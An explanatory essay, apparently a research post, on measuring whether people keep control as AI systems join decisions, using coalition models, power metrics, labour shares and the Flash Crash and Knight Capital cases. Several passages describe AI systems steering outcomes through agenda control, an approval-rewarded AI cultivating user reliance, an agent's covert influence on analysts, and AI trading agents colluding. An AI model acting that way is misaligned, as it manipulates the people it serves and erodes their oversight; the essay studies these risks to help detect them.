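Moon and Boudreaux built a model for RAND that uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make joint decisions, to study collective human agency. The Washington Stand describes this agency as people's ability to decide important matters that affect them all, such as how to use common resources and run their institutions.

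The model starts with a group that must choose between options. A coalition is decisive if it can settle the outcome whatever the others do. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive when any one member left. In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition. Any four are decisive too, but not minimal, because they would still be decisive if one left. *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016) calls a decisive coalition with only one member a dictator.

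Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics. The distribution of decisive coalitions shows how the power to decide is spread across possible groups. The size of the minimal coalitions shows how few participants are enough to decide. In a five-member committee, that is three under majority rule, five if the decision must be unanimous, and one if the chair can decide alone. The composition of the minimal coalitions shows how many of those participants are people.

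Suppose three people and two AI systems sit on the committee, with one vote each, and an AI system then replaces one of the people:

| Members of the minimal coalition | Three people, two AI systems | Two people, three AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | 1 | 0 |
| Two people and one AI system | 6 | 3 |
| One person and two AI systems | 3 | 6 |
| Three AI systems | 0 | 1 |

The replacement lowers the human share of seats only from 60% to 40%, but it transfers the ability to settle any question by agreeing among themselves from the people to the AI systems. The people then need at least one AI system's vote to settle anything.

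Detecting this change requires checking whether any minimal coalition consists entirely of people or entirely of AI systems. Coalition size doesn't show it, since a minimal coalition has three members in both cases. Averaging the composition of the ten minimal coalitions only reproduces people's share of seats, which is 60% before and 40% after.

The table also assumes that the AI systems vote independently. If the two on the original committee are copies of one model and always vote the same way, the three people can be sure of deciding the outcome only when they all agree. If each person is equally likely to vote yes or no, that happens a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, the people split two to one and the two AI votes determine the result, although the AI systems hold only 40% of the seats.

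### Losing seats and adding members

Moon and Boudreaux describe three pathways by which AI could erode human agency. Two of them occur together when an AI system replaces a committee member: fewer people have a role in the decision (human disenfranchisement), and AI systems gain decision-making power (AI enfranchisement).

Either can happen without the other. If one person leaves the original committee and nobody replaces her, two people and two AI systems remain, and a majority still needs three votes. The people can no longer decide by themselves, and the AI systems still can't.

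Adding AI members to a committee of three people has a more gradual effect:

| AI members | Human share of seats | Votes needed | Can people decide alone? | Can AI systems decide alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2 of 3 | Yes, if any two agree | No |
| 1 | 75% | 3 of 4 | Only if all three agree | No |
| 2 | 60% | 3 of 5 | Only if all three agree | No |
| 3 | 50% | 4 of 6 | No | No |
| 4 | 43% | 4 of 7 | No | Yes |

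Each person keeps their vote as agents are added. But once the first agent joins, two people who agree can no longer overrule the third on their own, even though people still hold three quarters of the seats.

### Choosing what reaches the ballot

The remaining pathway is AI agenda control, where an AI system has no vote but shapes which options people see.

Suppose a town has ten possible sites for a new school. An AI system picks two of them, and a committee of five people votes on which to use. People cast 100% of the votes and make up every decisive coalition, but they can't choose any of the eight sites the AI system left out.

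The system can do more than exclude those eight sites. Suppose it can predict how each member ranks all ten, and members vote for whichever of the two remaining sites they prefer. It can then get a particular site chosen by pairing it with one that most members like less. This works for every site except one that would lose to each of the other nine, and there can be at most one such site. The system could therefore secure any one of at least nine of the ten possible outcomes without casting a vote.

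Boudreaux told RAND that agenda control would be practically invisible, because people wouldn't know about the options the AI had excluded. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an article by a technology executive, gives the everyday examples of a recruiter with an AI-generated shortlist, a credit officer with a risk score, and a procurement director with a ranked list of suppliers. Each makes the final decision, but the software has already determined what gets their attention.

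A shortlist doesn't always take control away from the committee, though. If the committee told the system to leave out sites that cost over $10 million, and can check that it did only that, then the committee set the agenda. Officials also drew up shortlists for committees long before AI. The committee's control seems to depend on whether it can see what the system left out, add a site, or send the list back.

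A company could test for agenda control by restoring some of the options its system rejected. Suppose it adds one rejected applicant, chosen at random, to each of 100 shortlists of five names, without telling the recruiters which one. If the recruiters hire the added applicant about 17 times, as expected if all six were equally good, the system's exclusions are clearly affecting who gets hired. If they never hire the added applicant, the exclusions probably matter much less.

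### One coalition that decides everything

Moon and Boudreaux's model has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. The same participants settle every question, and nobody else's agreement is needed. On a committee with majority rule, by contrast, a member who loses one vote may be part of the winning majority in the next. A company would reach the end state if one AI system set the prices, hired the staff and allocated the budget, and no group of employees could overrule it.

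Taken literally, this definition also fits a jury that must be unanimous. The only minimal coalition is the whole jury, which settles every verdict, but each juror has a veto and nobody would call them disempowered. The number of minimal coalitions therefore has to be interpreted together with their size.

The single coalition could also be human. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* argues that some of the dynamics that might let misaligned AI seize power could also let the people controlling AI do so, which would politically disempower almost everyone. The composition metric would count a coalition of ten such people as 100% human. A more informative measure would give the number of people in the coalition and the number of others subject to its decisions.

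Moon and Boudreaux treat the end state as irreversible, but a coalition that decides everything could in principle decide to share its power. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux gives practical reasons to doubt that it would. AI systems in control might not give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly and complex.

These reasons suggest measuring how easily people could take a task back. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require keeping the expertise to do so. A company might test this by having its staff run the payroll without AI for a week each year. Measuring whether people could take a task back would also help distinguish delegation from disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people who delegate may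 still have effective decision rights and the option to replace the system.

Another recommendation is to consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. On the committee with two people and three AI systems, a rule that every majority must include a person would prevent the AI systems from deciding alone. The two people could then block any proposal by voting together, but they would still need an AI system's vote to pass one, even to undo a bad decision the committee had already made.

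### The ability to reach many goals

Identifying who can decide doesn't show how much there is to decide. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money brings power because it is useful for many goals, whereas someone in physical restraints can pursue very few.

Their formal measure, POWER, starts from a situation s and a range of possible goals. For each goal, it takes the best result that an agent could achieve from s, and it then averages over the goals:

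> POWER(s) = (1 − γ) ÷ γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the total reward under the best possible plan. R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent has no control over it. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

If an agent makes one permanent choice among k outcomes, and each outcome is worth a random amount between 0 and 1, POWER is the expected value of the best outcome, or k ÷ (k + 1). That is 0.50 for one option, 0.67 for two and 0.91 for ten. The AI system's shortlist, which reduces the school sites from ten to two, therefore lowers the committee's POWER from 0.91 to 0.67, while people still cast 100% of the votes.

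The weakness of POWER is that someone has to choose the range of goals. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some choices give the maximum POWER to a dead end. If the only goal considered is to stay at home, a person has as much power in a locked house as in an open one.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, avoids averaging over goals by asking what a person can guarantee for herself, whatever an AI adviser tells her. The same reasoning works for a shortlist. Suppose the ten school sites are worth 1 through 10 points to the committee. A helpful system would list the best site, and the committee would get 10 points. But the system could list the two worst, so the committee can guarantee itself only 2. Oberman draws on the republican idea of freedom, in which a person is unfree if she is subject to someone else's arbitrary power, even if they never use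 it, as a tenant is with a kind landlord.

Oberman also shows why measuring influence only once, at launch, may not be enough. In his model, a fraction of a person's behaviour follows the AI's advice, and the AI's messages can increase that fraction. For example, a driver stops checking the suggested route because it is usually right, and a year later can't find the way alone. If each message captures 10% of the still-independent behaviour, and the habit never fades, 65% of the person's behaviour follows the advice after ten messages.

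Whether an AI rewarded for approval would build reliance depends on how long it interacts with someone. In Oberman's worked example, the AI does best by just answering questions in sessions of fifteen rounds, but by cultivating reliance in sessions of sixteen. That threshold is specific to the example. The model leaves out people who use advice to make their own plans, such as a driver who infers traffic ahead from a suggested turn and picks another route. It may therefore overstate how much control such people lose.

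### Options that a person cannot use

One objection from online discussions of these measures is that options don't empower people who can't understand them. If an AI gives someone a remote control for the universe but doesn't tell her what the buttons do, she hasn't gained much power. Her POWER would still be very high, because it is calculated as if she always makes the best possible choice.

An older measure, empowerment, has the same problem. It is the maximum information, in bits, that a person's actions can carry about what happens next. Suppose the remote has seven buttons that each do something different, and pressing none leaves the world as it is. She can cause eight distinct outcomes, so her empowerment is 3 bits (2³ = 8), whether or not she knows which button does what.

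Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, replace the perfect decision-maker with a model of how people actually behave, including their limited knowledge and rationality. For each possible goal, they estimate C, the probability that the person would achieve it, with a discount for delay. They then combine the goals:

> individual power = log₂(sum of C²)

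Squaring C gives more weight to goals that a person can achieve reliably. If she knows what each button does, C is 1 for all eight outcomes and her power is 3 bits (ignoring the discount). If she has to press buttons at random, C is still 1 for leaving the world alone but only 1/7 for each of the other outcomes. The squares add up to 1 + 7 × 1/49, or about 1.14, so her power is about 0.2 bits. Labelling the buttons would raise her power to 3 bits without changing what the remote can do.

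This answers the objection, but the result then depends on the behavioural model. If the modeller wrongly assumes that she will find and read the manual, her measured power is 3 bits again.

Other measures count which outcomes are possible, regardless of who can bring them about. Suppose the doors in an office building open only when an AI assistant decides to open them. Every room is still reachable, but a visitor no longer controls which one she enters. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) points out that in a case like this, a measure of reachability would not change, but the visitor's empowerment would fall.

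Heitzig and Potham's method of adding up power across people also accounts for concentration by giving little weight to extra power for those who already have a lot. With its inequality setting at 1, two people with 3 bits each have a combined score of 2 bits, while one person with 6 bits and another with none have a combined score of about zero. The average is 3 bits in both cases.

### Income as a measure of influence

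Nobody can model every choice in an economy, but income is easier to observe and useful for many goals. Labour's share of income also indicates how much the economy still depends on people's work. Like the other shares, it varies with accounting choices.

One choice is between gross and net output. Net output subtracts the cost of replacing equipment as it wears out. Suppose an economy produces 100 units, pays workers 55 and loses 15 to wear. Labour's share is 55% of gross output and 65% of net output. If firms then invest in AI chips that wear out faster than their old equipment, the loss could rise to 25 units. With output and pay unchanged, labour's share stays at 55% of gross output but rises to 73% of net output. An AI boom could therefore raise labour's net share without workers earning any more.

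Self-employed people's income is also hard to classify because it mixes pay for work with profit. If employees earn 50 of the 100 units and the self-employed earn 10, labour's share is 50% or 60%, depending on whether those 10 units count as labour income. Statisticians can compromise by assuming that self-employed people's work earns the same per hour as employees' work. AI agents could make the problem worse. Suppose a freelance designer used to earn $60,000 and now earns $200,000 by selling work that agents do for her. Counting all of her income as labour income would raise labour's share even though agents now do the work.

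A separate AI share could count either what firms spend on AI or what the same work would cost without it. A firm that pays $1 million for AI services to do work that used to cost $10 million in wages could report either number. If competition halves the price of AI, the spending measure falls to $500,000, although the firm depends on AI as much as before. Part of the spending is also labour income, because it pays the AI company's staff.

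*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* warns that a few developers could capture much of the economic value from AI, and that whoever controls indispensable AI infrastructure could dictate terms to governments and industries. Income shares may understate this kind of control. Suppose a founder owns 10% of an AI company's shares, with ten votes each, and other investors own the remaining 90%, with one vote each. The founder receives 10% of the dividends but has 53% of the votes. The founder is therefore a dictator in the social-choice sense on anything shareholders decide by majority, because the founder's vote alone determines the result.

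### Inferring who has influence

A company's voting rules make the founder's power easy to calculate. Markets and cultures have no such rules, and even a committee's written rules may differ from how its members make decisions. In these cases, a researcher would have to infer the decisive coalitions from behaviour.

Measuring who could change the outcome is difficult when participants mostly agree. If all five members of a committee vote the same way in 96 of 100 decisions, only the other four decisions provide evidence of who can prevail over whom. The number of possible coalitions also grows from 32 for five members to over a billion for thirty. Simple majority rule removes the need to check each one, but not if members have informal vetoes or alliances.

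Data on real institutions are scarce too. Moon and Boudreaux note that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking the erosion of human decision-making. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that even for military systems alone, researchers still need a framework that defines gradual disempowerment. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new models might affect human decisions. In the meantime, Boudreaux suggests tracking changes in override rates, the time people have to decide, and the number of tasks an AI system has authority over.

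Informal influence may be the hardest to detect, because a person can have a vote and still defer to an AI. Conversation records provide some clues. *Who's in Charge?* rates reliance as moderate when, for example, a user struggles to function without AI and is distressed when it is unavailable. But such records don't show which decisions the user would have made differently without AI.

A randomised experiment can show who could change the outcome. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference (working out cause and effect from data) to analyse a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The participants didn't know this, and they chose the agent's option 86% of the time.

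A coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, so someone who ignored the agent would still have agreed with it half the time. The 86% agreement rate therefore overstates the agent's influence. A better measure is that participants picked a given option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it.

The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a much smaller effect, 17 points, which could have been chance. But its leans on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The agent seems to have influenced the recommendation mainly through the analysis behind it.

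Herdagdelen and colleagues deliberately chose decisions where the evidence supported both options, so the agent's influence may be weaker when one option is clearly better. Asking participants about this influence wouldn't have revealed much. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when explaining their choices, although 77% repeated its arguments.

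If one of the three people on the original committee defers to the AI systems in this way, the AI systems can in practice decide alone, even though people still hold 60% of the seats. Testing for that with coin flips would be reasonable when the committee is choosing between two equally good school sites, but much harder to justify when it is deciding which patients to treat, because someone could die if a worse option is chosen at random.

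## Testing the measures on cases of kept and lost control

A measure of human participation is useful as a warning only if it falls when people lose control and holds steady when they don't. Five tests help to check this:

1. Splitting: the measure stays the same when somebody splits one action into ten.
2. Padding: it resists activity that somebody creates to inflate it.
3. Stakes: it gives more weight to actions with larger consequences.
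4. Formality: it falls when approval becomes a formality.
5. Delegation: it doesn't fall merely because people delegate work that they can still direct and take back.

An investor loses no control if her broker's program buys the same shares with 900 orders instead of 90, so a measure of her control shouldn't change. Padding needs its own test because it is deliberate. Sellers on x402 paid themselves to look busy, and a company that had to report a high human share could make its staff click "confirm" on every software update. The stakes test is the hardest to apply because someone must judge which actions matter, but without it a measure can count a lunch order as much as a decision to close a hospital. The formality test is needed because a count of signatures would treat the Cigna doctors' 1.2-second denials as fully human.

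The delegation test is the most open to dispute. Boudreaux told RAND that each decision to delegate might make perfect sense, but that thousands or millions of them together could leave no human really deciding anything. A measure that falls with all delegation might address this worry, but it would have been falling since long before AI, and it wouldn't show which delegation was dangerous. The test also protects only work that people can direct and take back, and somebody has to check that they can.

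### Seven measures against the five tests

In the table, event counts depend on who performed each event, value weights on who owns the money, attention weights on who made what people see, and initiations on who gave the original instruction. The last row shows whether people could settle a question among themselves.

| Measure | Splitting | Padding | Stakes | Formality | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
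| Event counts | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Value weights | Passes | Partly | Partly | Fails | Passes |
| Attention weights | Passes | Partly | Partly | Fails | Fails |
| Initiations | Partly | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Final approvals | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Override rate | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Decisive coalitions | Passes | Passes | Fails | Partly | Passes |

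Event counts fail every test. Splitting orders or page loads into more events, or adding unnecessary ones, changes the human share, and every event counts the same regardless of its importance. Signing a document without reading it still counts as an event. Handing execution to a program adds machine events even if a person directs every step.

Splitting a transaction doesn't affect value weights, because ten trades of €200 are worth as much as one of €2,000. Inflating the weights takes money, but the same money can be passed around repeatedly. Money is also only a rough guide to stakes, since a €50 benefit payment may matter more to the applicant than a €50,000 trade does to a fund. Value weights can't show when human participation has become a formality, because owners still own their money after they stop paying attention to it. They pass the delegation test for the same reason, and would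 pass it even if the owner could never take the work back.

Splitting a work doesn't change its total attention weight if attention is measured in minutes watched, because cutting a film into ten parts doesn't make it longer. But bots can fake the minutes, and a popular joke counts for more than a court ruling that few people read. The measured human share doesn't change if an editor stops reading AI-written articles before publishing them. A cartoonist who has AI colour her drawings to her instructions may lose part of the credit, although she could easily do the colouring herself.

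Tracing initiations to the original instruction corrects for agents that split their tasks, but a person can still easily inflate the human share by sending one request as ten messages, which count as ten initiations. Asking for a blue button also counts as much as asking for a booking system. Nothing that happens after the instruction affects the share, including whether anyone checks the result.

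Counting final approvals measures control as poorly as counting events. Splitting a €10,000 purchase that needs a manager's approval into ten €1,000 purchases can remove the need for approval. A company can also raise the count by requiring signatures on trivial things, since a signature on an order for paper clips counts as much as one on a merger, whether or not the signer read the document. If the manager replaces individual approvals with a monthly limit, her approvals fall sharply, although she can still lower or cancel the limit.

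The override rate falls when reviewers stop reading, but also when the machine improves or people give it better instructions, so sensible delegation can look like neglect. Splitting one faulty proposal into ten, with the fault in only one, cuts the rate from 100% to 10%. Reviewers can raise the rate by changing commas, because each change counts as much as rejecting a €100,000 claim.

The measure based on decisive coalitions handles these cases best. Dividing a question into parts doesn't change who could settle each part, and extra activity by participants without a vote has no effect. But the measure counts a vote on the colour of the office walls as much as a vote on a merger unless somebody chooses which questions to include. Written rules also won't show that a member's vote is a formality because the member always follows the AI's advice, though an experiment might.

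### Four cases

Suppose an investor decides to buy €6 million of shares, sets a price limit, and lets an execution algorithm send 900 orders. She can stop the algorithm at any time. In a benefits office, an AI system drafts 1,000 decisions and an official signs them all unread. In a town, human architects write ten proposals for a school. An AI system scores the proposals and passes two to a committee of five, which votes. Finally, households own all the shares in some AI firms, but the shares carry no votes. AI systems run the firms, and nobody can replace those systems.

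| Human share | Investor | Official | Committee | Households |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event counts | 1 of 901, or 0.1% | 1,000 of 2,000, or 50% | 5 of 15, or 33% | About 0% |
| Value weights | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Attention weights | – | – | 100% | – |
| Initiations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Final approvals | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Override rate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Could people settle it? | Yes | On paper | Only between two sites | No |

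(Value is 100% for the official and the committee because they spend public money. Initiations are 100% for the households because people originally set up the firms.)

Only the investor has clearly kept control. Value weights, initiations and the override rate can't distinguish her from the others. Event counts and final approvals rank her below the official who reads nothing.

Even the coalition question needs care. The official could refuse to sign, so she formally decides every case. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes how formal authority could persist while effective influence disappeared, and she may be an example. If she has time to read the files but chooses not to, she could recover her influence by reading them, but she can't if her targets leave her two seconds per file. For the committee, the answer depends on whether the question covers two sites or all ten.

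The same paper considers people who remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose influence. The households fit this description, although they could still sell their shares or spend the income elsewhere.

### The Flash Crash

Automated trading is a real case for testing these ideas because programs already did much of the trading by 2010 and regulators investigated its failures closely. The programs at the centre of the two best-known failures followed simple rules, so these failures are evidence about automation rather than AI agents.

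The official account of the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 came from staff of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading. According to MarketWatch's summary, *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), markets were already falling when a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. In an earlier sale of at least this size, the company had combined manual trading with algorithms that took account of price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. This time it chose an algorithm that aimed for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and the sale took 20 minutes.

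That 9% is a participation share with a badly chosen denominator. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and soon began reselling them, which raised the volume, and the algorithm sold faster in response. At the worst point, high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, about 49% of all trading, while buying only about 200 more than they sold. If volume doubles from 100,000 contracts a minute to 200,000 because traders are reselling the same contracts to each other, a 9% target rises from 9,000 contracts a minute to 18,000, even though no new buyers have arrived.

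The E-mini fell more than 5% in under five minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at CME paused trading for five seconds, after which the price stabilised and began to recover.

A separate crisis followed in individual shares. Many firms' programs paused automatically so that people could assess the situation, and a significant number of firms then withdrew from the market. With so few buyers and sellers left, some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. Most prices had recovered by about 3 p.m. After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices 60% or more away from the shares' 2:40 p.m. prices.

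The HFT share was no use as a warning of the crash. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* (2010) that 16 high-frequency accounts made 34.2% of E-mini volume over the previous three days but only 28.6% on the day of the crash. Total volume had roughly doubled, so these accounts traded about 77% more contracts per day even though their share fell. The paper concluded that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash but made it worse by selling aggressively as buyers disappeared. Berman, an SEC adviser, said in the speech *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (2010) that 17 high-frequency firms made 40% to 50% of dollar volume in the stock markets, roughly the same as on the surrounding days. Neither paper's figures include slower automated trading, such as the fund's selling algorithm.

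Some of the orders that day may also have been padding. In 2015, US prosecutors charged the trader Navinder Sarao with fraud and manipulation, including using programs for spoofing, which means misleading others by placing orders one plans to cancel. According to Encyclopedia.pub, he placed thousands of E-mini orders just before the crash.

### Halting by rule

Regulators responded mainly with automatic halts. From June 2010, trading in a share stopped for five minutes if its price had moved sharply in the previous five, according to the SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*. Erroneous trades sometimes triggered these pauses, so in 2012 the SEC approved price bands that block trades too far from the recent average price. If the price doesn't move back inside the bands within 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

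The SEC also tightened the market-wide trading halts, which had not triggered during the Flash Crash. The old halts began at a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index. Under the new rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall stops it for the rest of the day.

These rules don't require a person to act when prices fall. The New York Stock Exchange called the market-wide halts an "automatic mechanism" in its Federal Register notice (2021) proposing to make them permanent. A count of events or approvals would attribute every halt to a machine, although people chose the thresholds beforehand. People also decided to cancel the 20,000 trades of 6 May, but that decision would count as one event, compared with 20,000 for the trades.

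### Knight Capital

The halts did not cover a firm whose own program went wrong. On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million after its order router malfunctioned for about 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a technician who had missed one of eight servers when installing new software. The old software on that server contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and orders meant for the new software reactivated it. A change in 2005 had stopped the function from detecting when an order was filled, so it kept sending more orders.

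Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades, or nearly 19,000 per order. Tracing each trade to its original instruction would credit all the trades to the customers. In March, Knight's chief executive had also signed a certification about the firm's risk controls without noticing that it left out what the SEC's rule required.

People at Knight had complete authority over the router and several chances to intervene. Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw a large position building up at the opening, but their monitoring tool didn't show the limits for each account and couldn't block orders. Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned. Staff tried to fix it during live trading by removing the new software from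 the seven correctly updated servers, which activated the old function on those as well.

### Two readings of automated trading

On one reading, people kept control throughout. A company chose the algorithm that sold the contracts, an exchange's rule stopped the fall, and officials cancelled the worst trades and introduced new safeguards within weeks. Kirilenko and colleagues think such crashes probably do little harm to how well markets allocate resources and risk. Knight bore its own loss, and the SEC punished it under an existing rule. Programs did a large part of the trading before and after these events, but people still owned the firms and wrote the rules.

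The evidence is less reassuring about what people could do while the failures were happening. Traders told the SEC's investigators that they didn't know what was going on and weren't sure whether the prices on their screens were real. Berman points out that Procter & Gamble's shares went from 23% down to 36% down in a minute because nobody in the market put up $25 million to buy them. They rose by more than a quarter in the next five minutes. The SEC needed three months to assemble the data on share trading, and Berman wondered whether markets had become too fast and complex for all but the most sophisticated firms to monitor.

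Some firms went back to manual trading that afternoon, but they could handle only a subset of their usual securities because volume had risen nearly tenfold. In InvestmentNews' *Are high-tech market makers making a mess of the markets?*, a former trading executive recalled that the specialists who once kept each share trading on the exchange had strict obligations and could lose the job if they didn't meet them, but electronic trading had left less of a role for people.

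Both readings seem right, but over different lengths of time. People controlled the rules over months, while over seconds they depended on safeguards they had set up earlier. CME had such a safeguard, but Knight's router didn't. The machine share was little help in either episode, because high-frequency traders' share of the E-mini fell on the day of the crash and Knight's router normally handled only about 1% of US share trading.

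### Taking the work back

Being able to stop a machine is different from being able to do its work. Suppose a firm uses a program to trade 500 securities and has ten traders, who can each handle five by hand. The firm can switch the program off in a second, but then it can trade only 50 of the securities, or 10%.

A 15-minute halt may be acceptable in a market, which closes every evening anyway. A hospital or an electricity grid can't close for even that long while people work out what happened, so the people in charge may be unwilling to stop the system even if they can. For such services, it would be worth measuring both how long staff take to stop the system and how much of the work they can keep going afterwards. An unannounced drill could measure both, and might have revealed Knight's missing procedure before it cost $460 million.

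People can sometimes keep control of work they couldn't do by hand if they can switch tools. Nobody could weave the world's cloth on hand looms, but a mill owner can replace one power loom with another. The investor with the execution algorithm could likewise switch to a different one. Switching gives people control as long as there is an alternative and somebody knows enough to choose it. It offers less protection if every supplier uses the same underlying model.

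Knowledge may be the first part to disappear. In a model by researchers at MIT, very accurate agentic AI discourages people from doing the learning that sustains a community's shared knowledge. If that knowledge falls below a critical threshold, it may not recover. More accurate AI could therefore make the work harder to take back, and the override rate would not measure that difficulty. Moon and Boudreaux add that reversing course would take institutional knowledge and working ways of deliberating together, as well as individual expertise.

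Regulators now face the same problem with AI agents. Human traders interviewed for *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) expect to keep their jobs for a while. But Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has warned that AI trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, considers it unrealistic to rely on a human in the loop for every agent action, Seers (2026) reported, and the Bank is considering switches that would limit or stop trading across the market.

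This would move human control from approvals to rules, as the circuit breakers did. That shift makes sense for sudden failures, but a price-based halt would do nothing if fund managers gradually handed their investment decisions to agents while prices stayed stable.

### Reading a few measures together

An obvious objection to all this testing is that no single number will do. None of the seven measures passes every test, and combining them into an index wouldn't help much. Suppose two benefits offices both have people sign every decision, and track two other measures as well:

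| | Both offices, first year | Office A, third year | Office B, third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that a person signed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Planted errors that staff caught | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Cases that staff could handle without the AI | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Average | 70% | 57% | 57% |

The averages fall by the same amount, but the offices have different problems. Office A's staff have stopped checking carefully and may need more time per case. Office B's staff still check well but could no longer run the office alone, so it needs to train or hire people. Reading the rows separately shows which stage has changed. A fourth row could cover shortlists by recording how often staff choose an option that somebody has restored to the list.

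Using several measures also makes it easier to pick a flattering one. Both offices could truthfully announce that people sign 100% of their decisions. A regulator could reduce this problem by fixing the list of measures in advance and requiring offices to publish every measure on it each year. Moon and Boudreaux similarly suggest that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could add the makeup of decisive coalitions to its existing measures of AI risk.

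Such a list suits a benefits office, which makes a defined set of decisions and can identify errors in them. It would be much harder to draw up for a culture, because songs are not correct or incorrect, so nobody can plant errors among them and count how many listeners notice.
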